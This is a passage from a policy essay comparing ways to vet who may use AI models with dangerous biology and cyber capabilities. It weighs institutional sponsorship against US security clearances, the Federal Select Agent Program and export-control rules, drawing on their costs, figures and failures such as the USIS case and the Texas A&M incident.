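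A drug company that has built its research around the model could easily lose more than that, but a university whose researchers can switch to a rival model might not. Feldman and colleagues anticipate this problem and propose that developers share a list of the people and institutions they have banned. A shared list would make bans much more damaging, including mistaken ones. A developer may also hesitate to shut out thousands of innocent researchers because of one bad colleague. If universities expect that hesitation, the threat of a ban will deter them less.

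### Three tiers and a route for outsiders

The framework in *Know Your Scientist* does not depend on vouching alone. It has three tiers:

1. Institutional gatekeeping. A researcher applies through her institution, which confirms her identity, role and proposed use. The developer keeps a list of institutions whose endorsement it accepts and sets a higher bar for riskier models. It also refuses anyone on certain government sanctions lists or with a conviction under biological-weapons laws.
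2. Output screening. Software compares what the model generates with known pathogens and hazardous functions. The developer can hold back an output and make inquiries if it doesn't fit the user's declared purpose.
3. Behavioural monitoring. The developer looks for suspicious patterns over time, and a human reviews the case before anyone loses access.

The same screening that Feldman and colleagues consider inadequate becomes more useful once the developer knows what the user is supposed to be doing. In their example, a researcher working on an influenza vaccine generates sequences that resemble viral proteins, and a reviewer lets her continue. Someone who had declared an interest in mitochondrial genomes would face a more serious review for the same output. In either case, the screening would still miss a dangerous design that resembles nothing known.

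The tiers also divide the work between the institution, which knows the researcher, and the developer, which sees her activity.

An institution can also sponsor visiting scholars, collaborators and independent researchers. It submits the request, vets the person and the proposed use, and continues to oversee that use. Any misuse counts against the institution's standing. Feldman and colleagues add that an institution's refusal to sponsor someone is a signal of risk. That signal seems weak, because a sponsor takes on the work and the blame but may gain nothing from the outsider's research, so it has reason to refuse good applicants.

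### Four difficult applicants

A foreign intelligence service could set up a biotechnology company with a genuine registration, a plausible website and perhaps some real customers. Feldman and colleagues concede that well-resourced states could get in this way, though they note that financial investigators have ways to detect people who hide behind complex ownership structures. A stand-in who passes individual vetting obtains one account. A front company with an institutional licence does more damage because it picks the users, which means the developer has delegated its vetting to the attacker. The developer could make fronts more expensive by asking for several years of financial accounts or visiting the laboratory, but an honest start-up might fail the same tests.

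A large university poses a different problem, because it is honest but may barely know the people on its campus. Visiting scholars and summer students come and go, and some keep their accounts after they leave. The central office that signs the agreement has never met most of them. The professor who invited a visitor knows more but wants the project to succeed, and may not ask awkward questions. As in Lavinda's case, the university may receive seats before anyone has taken charge of supervising them. A committee on the Type A model would help, because it brings together people who understand the work and people with no stake in it. Putting an expiry date on every visitor's seat would also help and take almost no effort.

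Licensing a one-person company amounts to vetting an individual. The owner chooses herself as the user, supervises herself and is the designated person accountable for safety. Controls against insiders mean little because the company has no one else to apply them. Since registering a company is cheap in many places, a rule that admits only organisations may do little more than add paperwork for freelancers. A developer that wants supervision has to ask for a second person, either a colleague or someone from a sponsor, who can see the logs and stop the work.

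The hardest applicant to assess may be a reputable firm with military clients. It could pass every check on its existence, governance and security, then give the model's output to someone the developer would have refused. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a platform that served life-science researchers, some with military ties. A developer that vets such a platform learns little about the researchers who use it.

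A ban on military clients would be too crude. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) regulates how people use its products and does not exclude any industry outright. Among OpenAI's biodefence partners, Lawrence Livermore also designs nuclear weapons, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory does much of its work for the US military. Defensive research may need the same organisms and methods as weapons research. The developer therefore needs to know who a firm's clients are and what they want, and the firm needs to hold them to the same conditions. Some firms will be unable to name their clients, and it seems reasonable to refuse those firms the most dangerous capabilities.

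Feldman and colleagues also concede that a malicious researcher with a genuine post could work slowly enough to escape monitoring. Models that anyone can download bypass the scheme altogether, so they think developers should not release such tools openly. They leave the criteria for trusting an institution, and the appeals process, to whoever runs the scheme. This leaves a lot undecided, because the decisions on all four applicants above depend on those criteria. For the riskiest models, they also consider having the federal government vet individual researchers, with institutions still doing much of the evaluation. So even they have doubts about relying on an institution's word for these models.

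### Why biology relies on institutions

Individuals can get access more easily in cybersecurity than in biology. Anthropic (2026) makes the Cyber Verification Program available on personal paid plans, and OpenAI admits individuals to Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's biology routes are for organisations, and Anthropic likewise invites organisations to apply for Mythos. The difference might arise because biologists need a laboratory, because the possible harm is more severe, or because few biologists work alone.

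The need for a laboratory is a decent reason to license institutions. A security researcher can do her whole job on a laptop, but a biologist usually has to test her designs on something living, and the institution where she does so can vouch for her. However, some computational biologists do no laboratory work, and others pay contract laboratories to run their experiments. The need for a laboratory also weakens the case for restricting the model, because if an attacker can do nothing without one, access to the model alone is less dangerous than it looks. Feldman and colleagues reply that controls on DNA synthesis leave gaps, because people can gather dangerous knowledge in advance or have the DNA made abroad.

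Severity accounts better for the difference between a developer's lower and upper tiers than for the difference between biology and cybersecurity. An engineered pathogen could spread from person to person and can't be patched like software. That is a strong reason for stricter checks in biology, but strict checks could apply to individuals as well as institutions. Catastrophic harm is also not limited to biology. Anthropic estimates that an attack on a typical Glasswing partner would affect 100 million people, and OpenAI also restricts its strongest cyber models to organisations.

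The number of independent practitioners probably explains much of the developers' behaviour. Freelancers and volunteers do so much security work that a scheme without them would leave many flaws unfound. Fewer biologists work alone, so society loses less in total by excluding them, though each of them loses just as much. But their small number is also a reason to include them, because a developer could probably interview a few hundred independent biologists, though it could never interview every bug hunter. It might learn more about those biologists than it learns about a university's 200 users.

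A better reason to let biology institutions choose their own users may be that many already have a committee that reviews hazardous work and can stop it. A developer can ask that committee to review the use of AI models too, whereas a two-person security firm has no such committee. But this argument only covers institutions whose committees actually review how people use the model. A biotechnology start-up without a committee has no better claim to choose its own users than a security firm of the same size.

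## Security clearances: a cleared person needs a cleared employer

An American engineer who works for a private contractor can pass every government check on her character for a security clearance and still not be allowed to see secret information, because her employer must pass a check of its own. The US government has run this joint vetting as a single programme for contractors since 1993. A clearance looks like individual vetting because people talk of "having" one, as they have a driving licence, and job advertisements ask for it.

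The government gives the engineer *eligibility*, a finding that it can trust her with secrets up to a given level. Her employer needs a *facility clearance*, which covers the company rather than a building. Neither a contractor nor its employees may see classified information until the government has approved the company, according to *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

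### From sponsorship to need-to-know

Suppose a forty-person software firm wants to join a classified Navy project. The firm and one of its engineers must complete seven steps before she can read the first document.

1. Sponsorship. The firm cannot apply for itself. The Navy's contracting office, or a contractor that already has a facility clearance, must put it forward.
2. Facility clearance. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which covers most classified contracts, examines the firm's owners, managers and record.
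3. Questionnaire. The engineer completes Standard Form 86, a long account of her life. The firm's security officer checks that it is complete and may not use it for anything else.
4. Investigation. Investigators check records and fingerprints and conduct interviews where the case requires them. Some agencies add a polygraph.
5. Adjudication. Officials weigh the findings against thirteen national guidelines.
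6. Non-disclosure agreement. She signs it in front of a witness, and her promise is to the US government, not to her employer.
7. Need-to-know. The firm may show her only what her own task requires.

The checks on the firm and the engineer can run at the same time, but she gets nothing until both succeed.

The thirteen guidelines cover allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of computer systems. A debt or a foreign spouse need not disqualify an applicant, because officials judge the person as a whole. They mainly assess whether she is honest and whether someone could put pressure on her. None of the guidelines covers her skill at her job or why she wants the secrets. Her purpose is set by the contract, which a government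 customer has agreed to. An AI developer often has only the applicant's word for her purpose, and this may be the most useful difference between the two systems.

Under the next section of the same regulations (eCFR), which covers employees, a firm may request clearances only for its own employees and consultants, and only for as many as the work needs. The section expressly forbids the firm to build up a "cache" of cleared staff. Someone with no employer or client therefore has nobody to request a clearance for her.

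A freelancer can work with classified information through a cleared client. The regulations treat a consultant as an employee of the contractor that hires her, and she can generally handle classified information only on that contractor's premises. However, DCSA can decide that a self-employed consultant needs her own facility clearance. AI developers could use a similar arrangement for freelance security testers. An approved client could give the tester an account for the length of the job, on systems where the client can read the logs.

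### What each check can find

To get a facility clearance, a company must exist under US law, have premises in the United States and have a record of honest dealing. It must also name three officials who qualify for clearances. eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures* makes the senior manager accountable for the whole operation, the security officer responsible for daily protection, and a third official responsible for a programme against insider threats. In a small firm, one person can hold more than one of these posts, which again raises the problem of a one-person company supervising itself.

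DCSA also checks the company for foreign ownership, control or influence. If a foreign fund buys a third of the software firm and gains the power to appoint a director, a check on the engineer would find nothing, because her own life hasn't changed. The company check should catch the purchase, and the firm can keep its clearance if it accepts measures that deny the fund access to classified information. The company check would not reveal the engineer's gambling debts, though.

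The insider-threat programme covers what happens at work. An employer can notice that someone has started copying files at night, which no government database records. DCSA's *ISL 2026-01* (2026), a letter to contractors, sets minimum standards for these programmes and requires firms to cover the programmes in their annual self-inspections. DCSA then carries out its own reviews, sometimes unannounced.

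If a firm fails to meet security requirements, DCSA has two main sanctions. It can invalidate the firm's clearance, which stops the firm from winning new classified work but lets existing projects continue if the government customer agrees. It can also revoke the clearance, in which case the firm must return or dispose of its classified material. The milder sanction would suit AI developers, who could stop adding users at a hospital while its five analysts who had done nothing wrong kept working.

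Supervising employers is fairly cheap per worker, though coverage is thin. DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities and spent $163.2 million doing so in fiscal year 2025, according to *Industrial Security* (2026) by GAO, Congress's audit office. DCSA's monitoring scheme covers about 984,000 contractor staff, so supervision costs roughly $166 per worker per year, not counting what the firms spend. By comparison, one Top Secret investigation costs $5,410, according to Defense One (2025).

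DCSA carried out just over 4,600 reviews that year. Defense Department guidance generally calls for reviewing each facility every 12 or 18 months, but at this rate an average facility would go about 33 months between reviews. The agency recorded 815 security violations and more than 1,000 weaknesses that firms had not yet fixed. Those totals include only what DCSA documented, so more frequent reviews might well raise them.

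### Long waits and unfinished alerts

The 984,000 contractor staff are about a quarter of the people in DCSA's main monitoring scheme, which implies about 3.9 million in all, including some in public-trust jobs that involve no secrets. Joining them takes a long time. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, reports DCSA's latest averages for contractors' first clearances:

| Stage | Top Secret (days) | Secret (days) |
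|---|---|---|
| Initiation | 20 | 21 |
| Investigation | 97 | 59 |
| Adjudication | 126 | 117 |
| Total | 243 | 197 |

The decision takes longer than the investigation. DCSA says AI is cutting some of the work from months to hours (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). But even if investigations took no time, a first Top Secret clearance would still take 146 days.

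Across the government, the fastest 90% of high-risk cases, which include Top Secret ones, took 148 days in early 2026 against a target of 75. This figure comes from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) by the Performance Accountability Council, the officials in charge of vetting reform. The report also lists 121,000 pending investigations at DCSA for April to June, while the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) puts the backlog above 152,000, up from 98,000 in January. The two documents may count different kinds of case. Older figures are even less reliable. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found that 86% of the timeliness data it analysed were inaccurate, and that much of what officials reported for 2020 to 2024 understated the wait.

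Around 80% of new workers can start before the final decision, on a preliminary one based on a clean form, fingerprints and a few informative checks. Only about half of agencies supplied data for that figure. Contractors' staff can also get temporary eligibility for classified information, normally for up to a year, if nothing adverse has turned up. An AI developer could likewise grant provisional access to its less dangerous tools while it finishes checking an applicant.

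Once someone is cleared, *continuous vetting* replaces the old reinvestigation every five years or so. DCSA stopped offering routine reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. Automated record checks now raise an alert when something changes, such as an arrest, and an official follows it up. This should catch problems sooner, but officials have to keep up with the alerts. At the Department of Homeland Security, they reviewed more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter, taking an average of 13 days, according to ExecutiveGov.

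DCSA has trouble reaching people who have changed jobs since the alert. Contractors told the agency that it sometimes contacts employees directly and brings in the firm's security officer only later, although the officer knows who still works there and how to reach them. An open alert can also block someone's move to a new project while she keeps working on the old one, which leaves a dangerous person in place and delays a harmless person for no benefit.

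### Paying for background checks by the case

The government has also bought vetting from private firms. Its largest supplier, U.S. Investigations Services (USIS), carried out background investigations for the Office of Personnel Management, the federal human-resources agency. The Justice Department alleged that from March 2008 to at least September 2012, USIS skipped quality reviews and passed incomplete cases to the agency as complete. Staff called this "dumping" or "flushing", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Firm that vetted Snowden reaches $30 mln settlement with US*.

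The alleged practice involved about 665,000 investigations, according to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *Review of Questionable Background Investigations* (2018). The Washington Times (2014) puts the figure at about 650,000, or 40% of USIS's workload. The Justice Department said the company did it to meet revenue goals. The agency that was supposed to supervise the work paid USIS $11.7 million in performance awards from 2008 to 2010.

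A former executive, Blake Percival, brought the case as a whistleblower. Washington Technology's *$30M settlement brings close to USIS saga* (2015) reports that USIS settled without admitting guilt. Rather than pay directly, it gave up claims to at least $30 million that it said the government owed it.

The allegation was that reviews were missing. Many of the underlying investigations may still have been sound, so it doesn't follow that 665,000 people got clearances they should not have had. But the government apparently couldn't tell a reviewed file from an unreviewed one, and it paid the same for both. A small audit might have exposed this if the missing reviews left any trace. If four files in ten lacked a review, a random sample of ten would have had a more than 99% chance of including at least one.

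An AI developer would create the same incentive if it paid an outside company for each applicant processed, or if it let a university fill its own seats without ever checking how it chose people. In both cases the developer should recheck a random sample itself, or pay someone to do it whose income doesn't depend on the number of approvals.

### Clearances for access to AI

Most proposals to bring clearances into AI concern the people who build models, not their customers. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consider two options for laboratory staff in sensitive roles. The government could extend its clearance process to them, or run selected checks, for example on links to foreign intelligence services, without issuing a formal clearance. Gekker and colleagues argue that commercial background checks cannot detect problems such as vulnerability to blackmail.

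The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out a private alternative to government clearances, with five levels of vetting for a laboratory's staff. The upper levels require interviews with employees and their referees, and two people must authorise critical operations. The standard describes this as the strongest approximation that private firms can feasibly achieve, but states that organisations may still need the government's help. If developers struggle to vet their own employees this thoroughly, they are unlikely to manage it for thousands of customers they never meet.

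The Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast Lane* argues that the government could use programmes it already runs to give cyber defenders access to advanced models. One precedent is an arrangement under which agencies keep a changing software system authorised by monitoring it, instead of reauthorising every version. If users' approvals carried over to new models in the same way, they would have to wait only once. Someone who began a Top Secret-style process when Fable 5 came out in June 2026 would, on average, get an answer in February 2027, three months after Fable 5.2 came out.

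Homeland Security already runs a scheme that resembles Project Glasswing. According to the eCFR, it gives classified information to critical-infrastructure firms, such as banks and power plants, and each firm names a cleared contact. The firms need the information because they have something to protect, and Anthropic chose its partners for the same reason.

Because many contractor staff already hold clearances, a developer might accept them as proof of trustworthiness. It would need the government's help to confirm that a clearance was still current, and it would still have to check the applicant's skill and purpose. The regulations also forbid contractors to use a facility clearance for promotion, so a company couldn't freely advertise its status.

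Other parts of the system depend on powers that only a state has. An engineer who leaks secrets can go to prison, and so can one who lies on her questionnaire. A developer can close an account or sue, but criminal punishment requires a prosecutor. Government investigators also have legal authority to ask about finances, foreign contacts and mental health. Few freelancers would, or should, tell a software company as much. The government can limit full clearances to US citizens because the secrets are its own, whereas Glasswing also has partners abroad.

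Even with all these powers, the system sometimes fails, as the leaks by Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira showed. A developer has one advantage over the government. It can usually see what a user asks the model to do, while the government often can't see what a cleared person does with a document after reading it.

Need-to-know is hard to copy for AI models. An official can read a secret document and judge whether an engineer's task requires it, but access to a model has no fixed contents to review. The same access can help an analyst examine her own hospital's firewall or another organisation's. Besides limiting access by field, developers could ask an organisation to list the systems its staff may test. The model could then refuse or flag work on any other system, but only when it could identify which system a piece of code came from.

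Sponsorship would be easier. A hospital could support its outside testing firm's application by confirming the job, the target systems and the end date, and the developer would still check the firm. A clearance sponsor normally vouches for the need for access, not for anyone's character. However, an agency that sponsors a firm for a limited clearance tied to one contract must formally accept the risk. A developer could ask sponsors for a similar commitment when a firm would not otherwise qualify.

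Clearances also transfer between employers fairly easily. DCSA takes about two days to approve a transfer within the Defense Department for someone it has already vetted at the same level or higher. Defense One's article also proposes keeping a pool of vetted people who could return to classified work. An AI developer could likewise store the results of a researcher's identity and competence checks. When she changed jobs, her old employer would end her access, and her new one, if it had its own approval, could give her access within days without repeating those checks.

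## Select-agent rules: registered laboratories and approved workers

Like security clearances, which protect information, the American rules on dangerous pathogens require the government to approve both the worker and her employer. A microbiologist who wants to study plague bacteria needs a job or visiting position at a registered laboratory, and personal approval after an FBI check.

*Select agents and toxins* are the pathogens and poisons that the US government considers a severe threat to people, animals or crops. They include the anthrax bacterium, the smallpox and Ebola viruses, ricin, and pathogens that cause several livestock and plant diseases. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates who may have them. According to FR Tracker, the criteria for listing an agent include how easily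 it spreads, whether treatments exist and how easy it is to produce.

American law once did little to stop people from owning select agents. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist with white supremacist ties, ordered plague bacteria by post on the letterhead of a nonexistent laboratory. Prosecutors charged him with fraud because possessing the bacteria was not a crime. In a 1996 law that it later amended, Congress found that individuals as well as organisations could use such agents as weapons, and that the government should regulate their transfer and possession, according to govinfo. After the anthrax letters of 2001, which the FBI later attributed to the army scientist Bruce Ivins, Congress banned certain people from possessing select agents. In 2002 it made unregistered possession a crime for anyone, according to a House report.

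### From registration to penalties

Part 73 of Title 42 of the federal regulations covers agents that threaten people. It allows an individual to register, but the programme sorts its registrants into five types, all of them organisations: academic, commercial, federal, state or local, and private non-profit. An applicant lists its premises, the agents it wants, everyone who will have access, and the work they will do. Inspectors visit before the programme issues a certificate, which typically needs renewal every three years. Approval can be slow. One of the seven organisations that the programme approved in 2024 had applied in 2019.

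Every registrant must appoint a *Responsible Official*, who has authority to act for the organisation and must ensure that it follows the rules. According to FindLaw's copy of the regulation, this person must also pass the FBI check and be physically present, not just available by telephone. OpenAI asks for a similar accountable person in its biology programme but mentions no background check. Registrants must replace officials who leave, and in 2024 the select-agent programme approved 46 changes of Responsible Official, one for every five registrants.

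The FBI then checks each worker. This *security risk assessment* is an electronic search of records, so it is much narrower than the investigation behind a security clearance. It looks for grounds that make someone a "restricted person". The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* lists them:

- an indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison
- a conviction for such a crime
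- being a fugitive from justice
- unlawful drug use
- being in the United States unlawfully
- a court finding of mental incapacity (the law's term is "mental defective"), or commitment to a mental institution
- nationality of a country that the US government lists as a sponsor of terrorism, except for permanent residents, or acting for such a country
- a dishonourable discharge from the US armed forces
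- membership of a terrorist organisation, or acting for one

Any of these bars the applicant automatically. Even a thirty-year-old conviction counts in full, though an official deciding on a clearance could discount it. eCFR's *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments* also allows the government, at its discretion, to refuse anyone whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of working for a foreign power, or anyone whose exclusion is necessary to protect public health and safety. An approval lasts at most three years, and an applicant can appeal a refusal.

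The rules define access broadly to cover anyone who could get hold of an agent, so a technician with a key to the freezer needs approval even if she never opens it. AI developers could usefully copy this definition. It would cover an administrator who can give herself a seat, whom a developer would miss if it checked only current seat holders.

To work with select agents, a person needs FBI approval and suitable education, training or experience, and their organisation must also decide that they need access. If the organisation ends someone's access, it must tell the government immediately and explain why. *Know Your Scientist* cites the scheme as a model for relying on institutions, although the government can veto any worker.

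At a worker's request, the Responsible Official can also ask the government to extend her approval to a second registered laboratory for a fixed period. The official must warn that laboratory immediately if her access ends. AI developers would need a similar warning if they let a researcher's checks carry over between employers. Otherwise, someone dismissed for misconduct could start at another employer the next day with a valid approval.

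Inspectors can arrive without notice and copy any relevant records, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Inspection Checklist for Inspections*. Laboratories must report any theft, loss or release immediately. A *release* includes any accident that exposes a worker, such as a needle prick or a bite from an infected animal.

When a laboratory breaks the rules, the programme can agree a correction plan with it, suspend all or part of its registration, or revoke the registration. It can also refer the case for a fine. Possession without registration or by a restricted person can lead to up to ten years in prison.

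### The figures for 2024

The programme's latest annual report covers 2024.

| | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered organisations at year's end | 230 |
| People with current approval at year's end | 8,902 |
| Approvals granted during the year, including renewals | 4,210 |
| People refused as restricted persons | 18 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Reported thefts | 0 |
| Reported losses | 9 |
| Reported releases | 273 |
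| Registrations suspended or revoked | 0 |

The programme refused one person for every 234 it approved. The check may find little, or people who know they would fail may not apply. Of the 18 refusals, seven were for being in the country unlawfully, six for convictions, three for drug use, one for an indictment and one on mental-health grounds. Some of the seven may have applied too early. The FBI's form, as reproduced by OMB.report, warns that a foreign scientist who applies before entering the United States will be classed as a restricted person, because no record of legal entry exists yet. Four of the 18 appealed, and none succeeded.

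Registered laboratories are inspected more often than cleared contractors. The programme's 196 inspections average one per registrant about every 14 months, compared with 33 months for contractors, although some visits were to new applicants and some laboratories had more than one. Newer data cover only inspection reports, of which the Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 in 2025. Two inspections found problems serious enough to need immediate action. A government funding lapse that autumn limited operations for 43 days and delayed 19 of the reports.

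The absence of thefts is encouraging, though the figures would not include an undetected theft. In one of the nine losses, the laboratory recovered its material. The other eight were record-keeping errors, such as a scientist destroying a sample without updating the inventory. The releases caused no illness. Unregistered laboratories, such as clinics that found a select agent in a patient's sample, reported 190 of the 273 releases. They provided medical follow-up for 876 people, compared with 69 at registered laboratories. Most of these exposures happened outside the organisations that the government had vetted, often because nobody knew that the sample contained a select agent.

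Registered laboratories must also inspect themselves every year. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Entities Generally Met Federal Select Agent Program Internal Inspection Requirements* (2018) found that they mostly did so, but that the CDC could do more to make these inspections effective.

### Extra duties for the most dangerous agents

Of the 230 registrants, 119 have registered for *Tier 1* agents, which carry the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and mass casualties. Tier 1 includes anthrax, plague, smallpox and Ebola. People who work with these agents need the same FBI approval as other select-agent workers, but their employer must also assess them before granting access and monitor them afterwards.

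The Federal Select Agent Program suggests that an employer might review a candidate's home addresses, past jobs, degrees, criminal records and references before granting access. It recommends judging the whole person, including anything in her favour. A referee might describe her judgement and honesty, and whether anyone could coerce her. An interviewer can ask about gaps in her history and her view of the safety rules. These checks resemble a clearance investigation, except that the investigators work for the organisation that wants her in the laboratory.

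After that, the employer must give workers ways to report concerns about themselves and each other, and train them to do so. It might also evaluate the worker's performance each year and periodically review her criminal record, her visa status and whether she still needs access. If it learns that she has become a restricted person, the Responsible Official must remove her access immediately.

The law requires suitability programmes but leaves most of their content to the employer. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* says that credit checks and drug tests are optional. At a minimum, inspectors check that the programme has a formal description and that the relevant workers have enrolled and been trained. An employer could meet that standard and still make bad decisions about people. The guidance also recommends that a second official review the programme for a different perspective, but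 lets the Responsible Official fill both roles if resources are short. Small AI customers would also struggle to provide a second reviewer.

The *FAQ* also advises that a security-clearance investigation may not be enough on its own. The investigation can establish that someone is honest without showing whether she meets the laboratory's other requirements.

### The 2009 dispute over personnel reliability

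This reliance on employers was deliberate. After the FBI named Ivins in 2008, officials considered a national *personnel-reliability programme* for everyone with access to select agents. The US military already ran such programmes for people who handled nuclear weapons and for its own staff who worked with dangerous pathogens. These programmes combine background investigations with medical and psychological evaluation, drug testing and continuing supervision.

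In 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended against a formal national programme. It saw too little evidence that such measures could identify a future insider threat to justify burdening research institutions. It also feared the programme would drive good scientists out of the field. The board preferred to strengthen institutions' existing practices through engaged leaders and a culture in which colleagues would speak up. That year a National Research Council committee also emphasised training and local responsibility. It wanted to keep the FBI check but let people appeal on the basis of their circumstances, not only to correct factual errors.

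The argument about evidence is strong because malicious scientists are so rare. If a psychological test wrongly flagged 5% of today's 8,902 approved workers, it would cast suspicion on about 445 people and might not identify anyone dangerous. Workers who wanted to keep their jobs would also have a reason to hide an illness from the assessor.

But the evidence for local supervision wasn't obviously better. A supervisor may notice that a colleague has become erratic but may not report him because she likes him, depends on his grant or fears a lawsuit. The board favored local supervision partly because of cost, since an institution that already manages its staff can watch them without a new federal bureaucracy. That is a good reason to start locally, but it doesn't show that local supervision would catch the next insider.

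The eventual policy was a compromise. In 2010 President Obama ordered officials to create Tier 1. In the order, reproduced by CustomsMobile, he also noted the concern that costly and complicated compliance could discourage legitimate research. Rules issued in 2012 then required employers to assess and monitor workers with access to Tier 1 agents. Scientists working with less dangerous agents did not face the extra scrutiny, and the government did not have to run a national reliability programme. AI developers could similarly ask for suitability assessments only for access to a model's most dangerous capabilities.

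### Texas A&M

In February 2006 a laboratory worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease that usually affects livestock, after helping to clean a chamber used for experiments with airborne bacteria. The university should have reported the exposure at once, but did so only in April 2007, after the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, had asked for its records.

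In June 2007 the CDC suspended all of the university's work with select agents. CDC investigators found further violations, including access by unapproved people. In February 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million, then the largest fine in the programme's history. It strengthened its biosafety arrangements, and its scientists later resumed work with select agents. By 2012 the government trusted the university enough to make it one of three national centres for developing and producing vaccines and treatments in an emergency.

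The fine was small for a large university. The suspension probably hurt more, but it also stopped the work of scientists who had done nothing wrong. It was still fairly well aimed, because the university itself had failed to report. If a single worker had hidden an accident from everyone, closing every laboratory would have been much harder to justify. An AI developer could apply the same distinction when an analyst misuses a hospital's access, suspending the whole hospital if managers concealed the misuse but only the analyst if they reported it promptly.

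Less reassuringly, the government learned of the infection because outsiders could request a public university's records. A private company would not be subject to such requests, so an AI developer that relied on its customers to report their own misuse might never hear about it. But a developer that keeps its own logs relies less on its customers' honesty.

### Counting vials and reading logs

The main difference between a laboratory and a hosted model is that a laboratory has a stock of material, which an inspector can compare with a list. Access to a model leaves logs of requests and answers instead, so several parts of the select-agent scheme would need substitutes.

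| Part of the scheme | Does it depend on physical material? | What could replace it for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Check on each worker | No | A similar check, if the developer can obtain the records |
| Responsible Official | Partly, because she must be on site | Someone who can read the logs and turn off seats |
| Inventory | Yes | Logs of requests and answers |
| Approval of transfers | Yes | Limits on account sharing, but nothing that stops a user from forwarding an answer |
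| Inspection | Partly | Remote review of logs, plus an audit of how the organisation chooses users |
| Reports by colleagues | Partly, because people share a laboratory | Shared projects in which colleagues can see each other's requests |
| Suspension | Partly, because the material remains | Immediate loss of access, but no recovery of earlier answers |

An inventory can miss a theft of bacteria, because a thief could take a trace, grow more at home and leave every vial in place. Model logs are better in this respect, because they record what someone did with the model as well as what she could have done. But a log helps only if someone keeps it and knows how to read it, so customers with zero data retention would have to keep their own logs.

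Even with complete logs, a reviewer may not be able to tell whether a request was legitimate. A laboratory that holds anthrax without permission has committed a violation, but a request for an exploit may be criminal or routine, depending on what the user was supposed to be doing. Registration gives laboratory inspectors this context because it includes a description of the work, which the registrant must keep up to date. In 2024 the programme approved 551 changes to the objectives or supporting documents of existing projects. An AI developer could require a similar description, but a security team that starts a new job every week would find it burdensome to keep updating.

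A laboratory needs permission before it sends a select agent anywhere, and the recipient must be registered for that agent. The programme approved 231 transfers in 2024. No AI developer could approve every transfer of a model's answers, because a user can email a copy in a second and keep the original. The nearest equivalent is a contract that limits whom users may share results with, but this does little to stop someone who already intends to break it.

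The scale would differ too. The programme supervises 230 organisations with an average of about 39 approved people each, few enough to keep track of individually. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need advanced cyber tools. A scheme this thorough seems feasible for the most dangerous biology capabilities, but not for all of cybersecurity. Even in biology, a developer would need the government's help, because it has no right to search FBI records and cannot send anyone to prison.

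An AI developer can close a user's account much more easily than a laboratory can shut down. A laboratory that gives up its registration must prove that it has destroyed its agents or transferred them to another registrant. Old material can still turn up decades later. In 2014, government scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storage room on the NIH campus. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* describes a plan to add a standard form for reporting such discoveries. Forgotten accounts are a smaller problem because the developer can find every unused one and turn it off the same day. But if a user has already saved a dangerous design, closing her account does not remove it, and no inventory lists it.

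## Export controls: nationality, end users and licences

The select-agent rules bar nationals of a few countries from working with dangerous pathogens. Nationality matters far more often in American export law, which restricts sharing sensitive know-how as well as shipping goods. In June 2026 the US government used that law to control access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within 18 days it moved from a rule about each user's nationality to a list of approved institutions, and then dropped both.

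The Export Administration Regulations cover civilian technology that also has military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. Whether a company needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

### Exports that never leave the country

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the rule that releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a Texas chip-maker employs an engineer from India on a work visa and a colleague shows her controlled designs, the company has made a *deemed export* to India. Green-card holders do not count as foreign persons. An Iranian-born engineer who has since become a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian, so she may need no licence for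 designs that an Iranian citizen could not see.

The test applies to her as an individual, but her employer handles most of the compliance. It must find out whether the designs are controlled for India and, if they are, apply for the licence and describe her background and job to BIS. When it petitions for her visa, it must also certify whether she will need a licence. It usually writes a *technology control plan* that specifies which files and rooms she may use, how the company will keep her out of the others, and who is responsible for enforcing this. If she moves to another firm, that firm needs its own licence.

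This is a form of joint vetting, but it reveals little about anyone's honesty. An American citizen recruited by a foreign intelligence service needs no licence, while a harmless Indian engineer may wait months for one. Nationality is better evidence of which government could put pressure on someone, and of where their knowledge might go if they returned home. An AI developer would gain more from copying the technology control plan than the nationality test. A hospital could write down who has access and who reads the logs, and the developer could ask to see the document before approving anyone.

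People don't always follow a plan or heed a warning. J. Reece Roth, an emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee, worked on an Air Force project that used plasma, an electrically charged gas, to control drones in flight. He gave two graduate students, one from China and one from Iran, access to restricted data. In 2006 he took some of the project's material to China, although the university's export-control officer had warned him before the trip that the project was restricted. In 2008 a jury convicted him of conspiracy, wire fraud and unlicensed exports, and a judge later sentenced him to four years in prison.

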